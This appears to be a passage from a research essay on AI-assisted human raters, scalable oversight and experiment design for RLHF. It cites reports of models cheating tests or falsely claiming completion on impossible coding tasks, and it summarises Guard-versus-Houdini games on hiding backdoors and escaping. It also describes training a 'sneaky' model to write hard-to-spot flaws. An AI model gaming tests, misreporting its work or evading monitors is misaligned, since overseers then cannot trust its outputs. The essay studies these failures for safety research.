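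A decision task here means choosing from a fixed set of options, such as picking the better of two chatbot answers. Writing a critique or a model answer would be a creation task. The gain on creation tasks is based on only 34 of the 370 results and could be zero, but results were clearly better on creation tasks than on decision tasks.

The last two rows matter most for what happens as AI improves. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate them with experiments that used the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy (73%) across tasks. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. With pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, which was better than either people or the AI alone.

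Vaccaro and colleagues' explanation is that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. If so, when an AI overtakes raters in accuracy, they also become worse at spotting the cases where they should disagree with it. This remains a hypothesis, because the meta-analysis compares different tasks and does not follow the same people while an AI improves past them. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and most of the AI systems were narrower than today's language models.

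In over 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the work in advance, as Jain and colleagues did when they gave people the sentences the AI was unsure about. Those three showed a gain of 0.22, but with so few results, the true effect could easily be zero or negative.

### Answers that somebody can check

Vaccaro and colleagues found that AI explanations made no difference on average. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) checked whether the same studies told participants the right answer after each item. Only 10 of the 74 papers did. In experiments with explanations, people and AI together outperformed the better of the two alone when participants got this feedback (g = 0.30) and did worse when they didn't (−0.31).

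This may be because feedback teaches people which explanations to distrust. The evidence is tentative because the positive figure comes from 24 results and its interval includes zero. Also, no study varied the feedback itself, so the experiments with feedback may have differed from those without it in other ways.

Even if feedback works, developers can give it only when somebody knows the right answer. Supervisors of a stronger system might therefore not have the same chance to learn as Bowman and colleagues' participants.

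*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, on which experts reliably agree about what is correct, from fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding whether a picture contains a bus is fuzzy because nobody can fully write down the rule, even though people do it well. The researchers, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is also systematically wrong.

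Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the aether, a medium that 19th-century physicists believed carried light. Experts shared this error for decades, until Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory led physicists to abandon it. Science often recovers from bad judgement because later results expose it. Bowkis and colleagues fear that a wrong judgement about whether an advanced AI is safe to deploy could do catastrophic harm before anything exposed it. Their paper gives reasons to expect hidden errors, but it reports no experiments and doesn't measure how common such errors are.

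### Long work and little time

A 5,000-word story is long by the standards of these experiments, but a single passage often settles a question about it. An assistant that finds that passage has largely answered the question. Whether a research programme supports its conclusion depends on how its many separate parts fit together, so no single passage can settle it.

Bowkis and colleagues describe a case in which ten papers each offer evidence that a new AI is not secretly pursuing its own goals. As an invented example, suppose a reviewer starts at even odds and each paper alone would triple the odds that the AI is safe. If the papers are independent, the odds become 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. If all ten rely on the same untested assumption about how such models behave, the odds may be little better than 3 to 1. A reviewer who treats the papers as independent could find no mistake in any of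 them and still be far too confident. An experiment that asks people about one paper at a time would miss this error.

Longer work also leaves less time for each part. Bowman and colleagues used a time limit to turn a task that educated adults can do into one they mostly fail. This is a convenient way to create people who need help, but they need a different kind of help from people who lack expertise. A hurried reader can recognise the right passage as soon as the assistant points to it, whereas someone who doesn't know contract law may read the right clause and still not see what it implies. Results from timed tasks may therefore overstate how much an assistant would help raters who lack expertise.

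In real work, time pressure also arises when AI agents produce more than people can review, which a fixed time limit does not imitate. This happened to the code reviewers in He and colleagues' study. Bowkis and colleagues expect the same in research, with more errors in total and less attention given to each.

### Questions on which experts disagree

According to Bowkis and colleagues, debate and similar methods assume that once a hard question is split into smaller ones, a single person can answer each clearly and correctly. In alignment research, one of these smaller questions might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about a large one. Experts disagree about such questions, and splitting them further may not help. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting a task is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider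 how often that is true an open question.

Experts can also disagree because they want different things. Two doctors may agree on every risk of an operation but disagree about whether an elderly patient should have it. More evidence about the risks would not settle their disagreement.

Researchers usually avoid such questions in experiments because they have no answer key. But without a key, an assistant's influence does not show up as error. Suppose 55% of raters favour operating when they judge alone, and 80% do after reading an AI's advice. The AI may have pointed out something important, or it may merely have argued well, and the developer could not tell which from the labels alone.

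### When the AI is rarely wrong

The AI is wrong half the time in consultancy experiments and a quarter of the time in Recchia and colleagues' experiments. A deployed model may be wrong much less often on the items a rater sees, and a rater who improves accuracy when the AI is often wrong can lower accuracy when it is wrong less often.

Suppose a rater rejects 60% of wrong answers and mistakenly rejects 5% of right ones. In an experiment where half the answers are wrong, the rater judges 77.5% of answers correctly, compared with 50% from accepting everything. If only 10 answers in 1,000 are wrong, the rater rejects 6 of those and about 50 right ones, so only about one rejection in nine is justified. The rater's overall accuracy is then about 95%, lower than the 99% from accepting everything.

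The rater's labels would still be useful for training, because the rater approves 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. But it is hard to keep the rater at that level. Someone who finds a real error once in a hundred answers has little reason to keep looking, and anyone rewarded for accuracy does best by not looking at all. Recchia and colleagues also say that raters may defer to the AI even without seeing its answer, as long as they can guess it and believe the AI is usually right.

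A low average can also hide high error rates on the hardest work. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026 for coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests in 45% of cases by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29%. Researchers could detect these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible. Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to leave mostly the errors that reviewers miss, so errors could become both rarer and harder to find.

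### Scaling laws for oversight

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how the chance of successful oversight changes with the strength of both sides. They set up games between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. AI models played both roles. Each model got a separate Elo rating for each role, as chess players do, and the formula for who wins is the Bradley-Terry formula in chess units:

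P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Houdini rated 400 points higher leaves it 9%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. They assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rises linearly with general ability, and levels off when there is nothing left to learn. The slopes of the two lines, one for the Guard and one for the Houdini, show which role benefits more from greater general ability.

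| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which debater is right | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping | Guard | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% is barely better than picking a side by coin flip. In the other games, a player who acts at random almost never wins, so the percentages are not directly comparable.

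The estimates assume nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed, so the total chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps therefore helps only if the game favours the Guard, meaning that catching misbehaviour is easier than hiding it. Suppose both roles gain one rating point for each point of general ability, and the target is 400 points more capable than the first Guard. If the game is even between equally capable players, the Guard has a 9% chance of success in one step. With two steps of 200 points, the chance is 24% at each step and 6% overall. If the game favours the Guard by 400 points, the chance is 50% in one step, or 76% at each of two steps and 58% overall.

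The numbers depend on several strong assumptions. The calculation treats the steps as independent, although an error at one step could easily carry over to the next. It also assumes that the straight lines continue beyond the models measured, which date from early 2025 or before. The researchers told the models to deceive rather than training them to do so. In the code game, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their flawed programs worked as intended, not because the flaws were harder to spot. The measure of general ability comes from people's votes on chatbot answers, so it partly reflects what people like.

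The rise in debate's results as judges improved also has a less encouraging explanation. Recchia and colleagues point out that the questions stayed equally difficult, so stronger judges may simply have known more of the answers. They raised the same doubt about the people in Bowman and colleagues' experiment. A fairer test would make the questions harder as the judges got better.

None of the Guards was a person. People's ability does not rise with each new generation of models, so in this framework the gap between a human Guard and the newest Houdini keeps growing. With nested oversight, people would be directly responsible for only the first step, but a mistake there could affect every later one. The slopes probably also depend on the method, since more persuasive AIs helped Khan and colleagues' AI judge in debate but misled it in consultancy.

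### Whether human labels are disappearing

This would matter less if developers no longer trained on people's ratings, and they seem to be replacing many of them. Language models did most of the labelling for Skywork-Reward-V2 in 2025, and an AI judge supplied all the rewards in Google DeepMind's 2026 debate study. Developers can also reward a model automatically when its program passes a test or its answer matches a known result. Bowkis and colleagues cite a 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, for the idea that training on more and more kinds of tasks that can be checked automatically will also improve models on tasks that can't be.

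This objection is right when the automatic check is sound, because a rater's tiredness or gullibility cannot affect a reward that no rater gives. But people still choose the check, and a poor check can train the same behavior as a poor rater. In Wen and colleagues' study, the model's programs became more misleading when the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests.

Bowkis and colleagues doubt that skill at checkable tasks will carry over to hard, fuzzy ones. Models write well, but human feedback and AI self-critique explain this better than training on mathematics and code does, because people can judge writing. Suppose a developer wants a model to design experiments that reveal whether another AI is honest. The developer could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, which are easy to score. But someone would still have to judge whether those tests measure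 honesty well, and if they don't, the model learns to predict bad measurements.

People also write the rules for how models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. In Jain and colleagues' 2025 system, people still rated the hardest sentences. Bowkis and colleagues describe a similar role for people in automated research, where they at first set the goals and decide whether the evidence is convincing, and later act more like a research funder that reviews the results.

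AI raters also need validation, and people's errors during validation can pass unnoticed into a very large number of labels. Suppose an AI rater is wrong on 10% of items, mostly because it overrates confident answers. The developer checks it against human labels, but people make the same mistake on 80% of those items. The AI rater then disagrees with people on only 2% of items and appears to be 98% accurate. The developer approves it, and it goes on to make errors on 10% of items across millions of labels that no one reviews.

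When a task has sound automatic checks, automation makes training depend much less on raters. For other tasks, it leaves fewer human judgements, each with more influence on the model. That could be an improvement, because money saved on routine labels can pay for experts who have more time for each judgement. This would reduce errors caused by haste or lack of knowledge, but not errors that the experts share with one another or with the AI they are checking.

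## Experiments that would test the dependence

None of the studies described so far traced how people's reactions to an AI assistant affected a trained model and then checked that model against the truth. Such an experiment would need a suitable task, and Irving and Askell explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* why one is hard to find.

### What makes a good task

Irving and Askell intended their nine criteria for debate, but most apply to any test of assisted judgement. The table compares the criteria with the two kinds of debate they tried informally, the cat-or-dog image game and debates between experts.

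| Criterion | Image game | Expert debate |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenters know the true answer | Yes | Roughly, where experts agree |
| The false answer is plausible | Yes, the judge sees almost nothing | Yes, to a layperson |
| Debaters know more than the judge | Yes | Yes |
| A full proof exceeds the length limit | Yes, it would list the pixels | Usually |
| The judge can check some facts | One pixel from each debater | A short quotation from Wikipedia |
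| Nothing but the argument gives the liar away | No | Partly, if judges read a finished transcript |
| There are enough questions and people | Yes | Difficult and expensive |
| The task targets a known bias (optional) | No | Possible |
| The task is realistic (ideally) | No | More so |

Several of these criteria conflict. Questions with known answers are often too easy, while those on which a falsehood sounds plausible are often too hard to settle. Questions that expose an ethical bias rarely have an agreed answer. Experts who know enough to debate a realistic question may be bad at lying because they have spent their careers trying to tell the truth. Irving and Askell suggest running many different experiments that each meet some of the criteria, although this could miss problems that appear only in combination.

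The image game shows how a task can favour honesty for the wrong reason. Debaters draw rectangles on a picture that the judge can't see and claim, for instance, that one contains a floppy ear. The honest player can narrow the dispute to smaller and smaller areas until a single pixel exposes the lie. But the judge can also ask each player to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds. This is easy for an honest person but hard for a human liar, who has to invent the details. An AI liar might have no trouble doing so, so an honest person's win by this method would reveal little about debates between AIs.

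The expert debates were more realistic but slow. One was about how fast quantum computers could solve a well-known class of logic problems. Both debaters held the same view, and one of them lied. Each could quote one sentence from Wikipedia, and the whole debate was limited to 3,000 words. An earlier debate, in which the debaters could take back their moves, lasted many hours. At that pace, few teams could collect hundreds of debates.

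### Whether people should still play the AI

Irving and Askell proposed using people as debaters mainly because models could not yet argue fluently, but now they can. They also wanted social scientists to be able to run experiments without expertise in machine learning. That reason is now weak because anyone can prompt a model to argue a case, although training an assistant to win approval still takes that expertise.

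Their remaining reason was that knowledge about people would outlast any particular training method: "The algorithms may change; humans will not." That reason still holds, but it supports using people as judges, not as debaters.

Irving and Askell wanted to know whether honesty is the winning strategy in a debate when both sides play well. They saw that with human debaters, the honest one might win only because the opponent lies badly. This drawback is larger today, since AI was more persuasive than world-champion debaters in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

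In a pilot study, a few sessions with skilled human consultants would still help to detect when a model argues too weakly for a falsehood, as GPT-4 seems to have done in Michael and colleagues' consultancies. Weak arguments of this kind make the judges look better than they are.

### One experiment, from ratings to a trained model

Computer programs suit the full experiment because hidden tests can determine the correct answer without relying on raters. Raters would read a description of a programming task and choose the better of two AI-written programs, exactly one of which passes all the hidden tests. The wrong program would pass the obvious tests, making it plausible. Raters could run both programs to check them.

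The research team randomly assigns each rater to one version of each condition:

| Condition | Versions |
|---|---|
| Realism of the task | A short function, or a change to a project with many files |
| Strength of the assistant | Picks the right program in 75% of pairs, or in 95% |
| Type of assistance | Evidence such as test results, a verdict with reasoning, or a debate |

This makes 12 groups, and an unaided group for each task brings the total to 14. The realistic task should be about as hard as the other one, so that the team can tell the effect of realism from that of difficulty. To match them, the team can use a pilot study to select pairs on which unaided raters are right about 70% of the time in both versions.

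These conditions change only the help, so the team also needs to vary how people react to the same help. In every assisted group, a random half of the raters record a choice before they see the help and a final choice afterward. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which such a step reduced over-reliance.

Beck and colleagues pushed reactions in the opposite direction by requiring people who flagged an AI error to supply the correct value. With this requirement, people engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect in that experiment, so money is a less promising way to change how people react.

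The team then trains a reward model on each group's final choices and uses it to train a policy, the model that writes the programs. All the training runs start from the same models and use the same prompts, pairs of programs, number of labels and settings. For the main comparison, the team pools the assisted groups and trains one policy on labels from raters who chose before seeing the help and another on labels from raters who saw the help before choosing. Both sets of labels come from the same mix of assistance, so a difference between the policies must come from raters' reactions to the help or from chance.

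Several details determine whether the comparison is fair:

- The reward model should see everything the raters could see, which Chandna and colleagues found was not so in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment.
- A single policy per group is a sample of one, however many labels went into it. The team can repeatedly draw a new sample of raters from each group and retrain, to find out how much the policies vary by chance.
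- Assisted raters might make fewer errors overall but concentrate them where the AI is wrong. As a control, the team can take the answer key, flip labels at random until they are exactly as accurate as the raters' labels, and train a policy on those. If the policy trained on real ratings is worse, the pattern of the errors did the damage and not their number.

The team scores every policy on several thousand new problems, using hidden tests that the raters never saw. Checking the reward model against more ratings would not be enough because, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, this can't reveal the bias when the ratings come from the same affected group. New raters should also judge a sample of the programs, because a policy whose approval rises while its test results get worse has learned to persuade. The team should take both measurements at several stages, since the damage may appear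 only after a lot of training.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports the closest precedent. The same people labelled three sets of answer pairs, each under different conditions, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 when people saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when they also had guidance on what to look for, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and language models. The researchers had checked that the sets themselves led to differences of at most 0.6 points, so the choice of data could easily explain the 0.4-point gain but is unlikely to explain the 3.2-point gain.

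That test shows that a team can train reward models on labels collected under different conditions and measure a difference. But it varied the help people received rather than their reactions to it, combined web search with AI assistance, and did not include training a policy on each set of labels.

An experiment with one batch of ratings is also simpler than production training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes human labels as expensive and often offline, meaning developers collect them in advance. A policy may then learn tricks that no rater has had a chance to reject. Researchers could have the same groups rate the trained policies' programs, then train again on those ratings. This would show whether people correct the tricks or reward them.

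### How many judgements it takes

The most important measurement at the rating stage is raters' accuracy on items that the AI gets wrong. Suppose unaided raters are right on 70% of these items and the team wants to detect a fall to 60% with assistance. If a reward model learned such labels exactly, with β at 5 and both answers equally common at the start, that fall would raise the trained policy's share of wrong answers from about 1% to 12%. Jain and colleagues observed a larger fall, from 61.5% to about 45%. If that fall also occurred in comparisons between two answers, the policy's share of wrong answers would rise from 9% to 73%.

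For two groups of equal size, the number of independent judgements needed in each is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall. With p₁ = 0.7 and p₂ = 0.6, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353.

Judgements by the same person are not independent, because some people are more careful or more trusting than others. If each rater judges 20 of the AI's errors and the correlation between one rater's judgements is 0.1, the team has to multiply the 353 judgements per group by 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9. Each group then needs about 1,024 judgements, and so 52 raters.

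The rater also has to work through the items that the AI gets right. To see 20 errors, a rater must go through 80 items if the AI errs on 25% of them, and 400 if it errs on 5%. At about 14 ratings an hour, the pace in the later rounds of Jain and colleagues' study, 80 items would take each rater about 6 hours and 400 would take about 29.

Using more raters for less time each is more efficient:

| AI errors each rater judges | Judgements of errors per group | Raters per group | Items per rater, AI wrong on 25% | Items per rater, AI wrong on 5% |
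|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 494 | 99 | 20 | 100 |
| 10 | 671 | 68 | 40 | 200 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 52 | 80 | 400 |

With an AI that errs on 5% of items, 99 raters averaging 100 ratings each would complete 9,900, while 52 raters averaging 400 each would complete 20,800. But short sessions mostly measure beginners, and Jain and colleagues found that assistance that helped new raters no longer helped practised ones. A team that wants to predict what happens in a permanent workforce may have to pay for the longer sessions.

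The correlation of 0.1 is an assumption. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say that nobody has directly measured how strongly RLHF raters' judgements are correlated. Beck and colleagues planned their study with a multiplier of 1.25, estimated from earlier work on the same data. If that multiplier reflects only repeated judgements by the same person, then with ten judgements per person it implies a correlation of about 0.03. With each rater judging 20 errors, the team would need 28 raters at a correlation of 0.03 and 85 at 0.2. A small pilot study could narrow this range before the team commits to a budget.

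The figure of 52 raters is for one comparison between two groups. If the team compares each of the 12 assisted groups with an unaided one and tightens the significance threshold to allow for 12 tests, it needs about 90 raters per group. Testing whether the fall is ten points larger on the realistic task than on the simple one takes four groups, each with about twice as many judgements as a group in a single comparison. Irving and Askell raised this last question, and an experiment just large enough to detect over-reliance would probably be too small to answer it.

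Raters should also judge many different errors. If all 52 people see the same 20 programs, the result may reflect something peculiar to those programs.

### Why planted errors change the result

The team could save time by raising the share of errors. If half the assistant's recommendations are wrong, a rater needs only 40 items to see 20 errors, instead of 400. The team can collect real errors by running the assistant on a much larger set of problems and oversampling those it got wrong, which avoids artificial mistakes that no AI would make.

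A rater who keeps catching errors will stop trusting the assistant. Suppose a rater who is right 70% of the time disagrees with the AI, and the two err independently. If the AI is right on 95% of items, there is an 89% chance that it is right here, so the rater should defer. If the AI is right on only half of them, the chance falls to 30%, and the rater should overrule it. An experiment with many planted errors could therefore find no over-reliance among raters who would defer almost every time at work. Recchia and colleagues raised a similar objection to consultancy experiments, in which half the answers are wrong.

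The order of errors matters too. Beck and colleagues cite a study in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. In their own experiment, they made the first three of ten suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, to test whether early impressions affect how people treat the later ones.

A practical compromise is to randomise the error rate as well, with some raters seeing errors in 5% of items and others in 15%, 25% or 50%. The team can then estimate how reactions change with the error rate, and needs only a modest number of raters at the low, realistic rates, where errors accumulate slowly. It should also ask raters how often they think the assistant is right. Before training the reward models, the team has to weight the items so that errors are as common as they would be in real use. Otherwise it would exaggerate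 the effect of the raters' mistakes on the policy.

### Fatigue

To measure fatigue, researchers have to decide how long people work. In Jain and colleagues' experiments, participants could take part for between one and three hours, so those who stayed longest may have liked the task more. A fatigue experiment would randomly assign people to one hour or three, pay the same hourly rate, and count everyone in their assigned group even if they leave early. It would also randomize the order of the items, so that the late ones are no harder than the early ones. Half of each group would have an AI assistant.

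Accuracy alone would not show what tired raters do. In an invented example, an AI assistant is right on 75% of items, and fresh raters who use it are right on 80% of those items and 60% of the rest.

| Rater's state | Where the AI is right | Where the AI is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 80% | 60% | 75% |
| Tired, guesses on a fifth of items | 74% | 58% | 70% |
| Tired, copies the AI on a fifth of items | 84% | 48% | 75% |

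If tired raters copy the AI, overall accuracy doesn't change, so a developer who monitored only overall accuracy would not see the fatigue. Copying is worse for training than guessing, because raters' accuracy falls below one half on items the AI gets wrong, and the reward model learns to prefer the wrong answer.

Researchers could also measure runs of identical labels, which takes little extra work. Among the three students whom Abdulmumin and colleagues followed, the average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in the training batch to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last batches. Runs of five or more became more common at about the time when agreement fell most steeply, mainly for two of the three. However, the batches contained different tweets, and a batch with mostly negative tweets produces longer runs even from an attentive person. Researchers can avoid this problem by placing the better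 of two programs on the left or right at random. A careful rater's runs will then average about two, and longer runs suggest inattention. The measure would miss a rater who copies the assistant, because that rater's choices would still switch between left and right, so researchers need the accuracy figures as well.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest a similar check of developers' existing records. Their hypothesis would be supported if drift within a session persisted after adjusting for topic, model version and changes to the instructions, and weakened if the drift disappeared. This check costs far less than an experiment, but it can't rule out that raters who work long sessions differ from the rest.

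### Persuasion

A persuasion experiment would compare two assistants trained from the same model, one to get its recommendations accepted and the other to make correct recommendations. Both would get the same amount of training and the same length limit, since a longer text can persuade simply by containing more claims.

Researchers can do this training without human ratings at every step. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes training in which a "helpful" model writes correct solutions that convince an AI verifier, and a "sneaky" model tries to convince it of incorrect ones. The researchers then gave the sneaky model's solutions from different rounds to people with limited time. Over successive rounds, the flaws in these solutions became more localised and harder for people to spot. A team could likewise train an assistant against a model of raters and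 then test it on real raters.

The approval-trained assistant will probably also be wrong more often, which would lower raters' accuracy even if they reacted to both assistants the same way. To separate this effect from persuasion, researchers should compare the assistants on items where both recommend the same wrong answer. If raters accept that answer more often from the approval-trained assistant, its arguments are more misleading. Researchers should also compare the assistants on items where both are right. If raters accept the approval-trained assistant's right answers more often by the same margin, it may just write more clearly.

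Testing new raters after each round of training would show whether the gap keeps growing. A gap that levels off early would suggest that people have a limited number of weaknesses an assistant can exploit. Researchers should then train a policy on each group's labels, as in the main experiment, because persuading a rater on a few unusual items may not affect the finished model.

### Bias

The simplest test of bias is to hide the model's answer from some raters and show it to others, as Schroeder and colleagues did. By the strictest standard, which required all five workers to choose a label, workers chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they could not see them and 38% when the screen highlighted them in advance.

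Schroeder and colleagues also repeated the experiment with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1. The two models' labels agreed only moderately, at 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But in both cases, workers' labels agreed with those of the model that supplied their suggestions at 0.79. So the shift can't be due only to AI help leading everyone to the same better reading of the text.

A stronger version would randomise the answer the AI supports. Researchers would prepare a recommendation for each of two answers, A and B, and show each rater one of them at random. The AI's pull is the share of raters who choose A when it recommends A minus the share who choose A when it recommends B. If those shares are 80% and 55%, the pull is 25 percentage points. Researchers can calculate this without an answer key, so the design also works for questions about values, such as whether an elderly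 patient should have an operation. It does not show whether the pull is harmful, because a good argument should change some minds. Giving some raters the recommendation without the reasons would separate deference to the AI from the effect of its reasons.

To test for confirmation bias, researchers also need to know what people believed beforehand. Beck and colleagues surveyed participants' attitudes to AI a week before inviting them to a seemingly unrelated task, so that the survey would be less likely to influence their answers in the task. Researchers could ask raters about their beliefs on the disputed subject in the same way, then check whether the AI's recommendation influences them more when it matches those beliefs. Raters may agree with a matching recommendation because they would have chosen that answer anyway, so each belief group needs some raters who see no recommendation.

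Each rater could also work both with and without the AI, so that differences between people don't affect the comparison. *AnnoABSA* (2026) used this design to measure labelling speed. Every participant had one session with suggestions and one without, on separate days to avoid fatigue, and the researchers varied the order of the sessions and the texts used in each. The design is less suitable for measuring bias, because someone who learns a way of judging from the AI on the first day may keep using it on the second, while someone who starts alone has nothing comparable to carry over. Using separate groups avoids this problem but requires more people.

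### Which results would count for and against the dependence

In the main experiment, the clearest evidence comes from comparing raters who chose before seeing the help with raters who did not:

| Labels on the AI's errors | Trained policies | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| More accurate when raters chose first | More correct when raters chose first | Strong evidence for the dependence |
| More accurate when raters chose first | Practically equal | Evidence against it on this task |
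| Equally accurate | Practically equal | No test, because the reactions did not change |
| Equally accurate | Different | Labels on other items, or chance, made the difference |

The team needs to define "practically equal" before the experiment starts. If they decide that a gap of 3 percentage points would matter, the policies count as practically equal only if the whole range of plausible differences lies within 3 points in either direction. A difference that isn't statistically significant could still be large, especially if the policies vary a lot between training runs.

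The other conditions would show when people's responses matter. If the gap between the policies is much larger on the realistic task, Irving and Askell were right that simple tasks can hide the problem. If the gap is about the same on both tasks, researchers could learn from cheap experiments. If the gap is smaller with the stronger assistant when error rates are equal, better AI makes training less sensitive to how people react. If it is larger, developers will need better judges as their models improve.

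Some results would indicate a different problem. If every policy does badly, including those trained on unaided ratings, the task is probably too hard for people, and changing how they respond to assistance would help little. If assisted raters produce a worse policy than unaided ones but choosing first makes no difference, the assistance itself may be the problem, or choosing first may be too weak a remedy. The extra work that Beck and colleagues required for corrections would then be worth testing as a second way to change how raters respond.

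Even a clear result would come from one year's models and from programming tasks with definite answers. Irving and Askell expected comparisons to carry over to later systems better than absolute figures would. A finding that evidence leads to a better policy than verdicts do is more likely to hold for the next model than a finding that raters catch 60% of errors. Developers could use such a ranking to choose a form of assistance, but they would have to measure the error rate again for each new model to decide whether the ratings are good enough to train on.
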